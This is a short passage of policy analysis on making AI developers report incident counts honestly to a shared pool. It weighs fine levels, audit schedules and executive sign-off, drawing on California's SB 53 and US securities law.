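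Penalties should therefore apply to false figures rather than high ones. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to report a covered incident. If a similar fine applied to false entries in the pool and an inspector audited one developer each quarter, the expected cost of a lie would be a sixth of $1 million, or about $167,000, which is trivial for a company that spends billions on computing. Auditing every developer once a year, on an unpredictable date, and checking all four quarters would raise the expected cost to as much as $4 million a year.

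A law could also require a named executive to sign each count, as US securities law does for company accounts. The signed commitment would then be evidence in court of exactly what the executive had certified. But if the pool were voluntary, a lawyer might reasonably advise a developer not to join, because the executive would be signing a number that depends on thousands of employees noticing and reporting what their models do.
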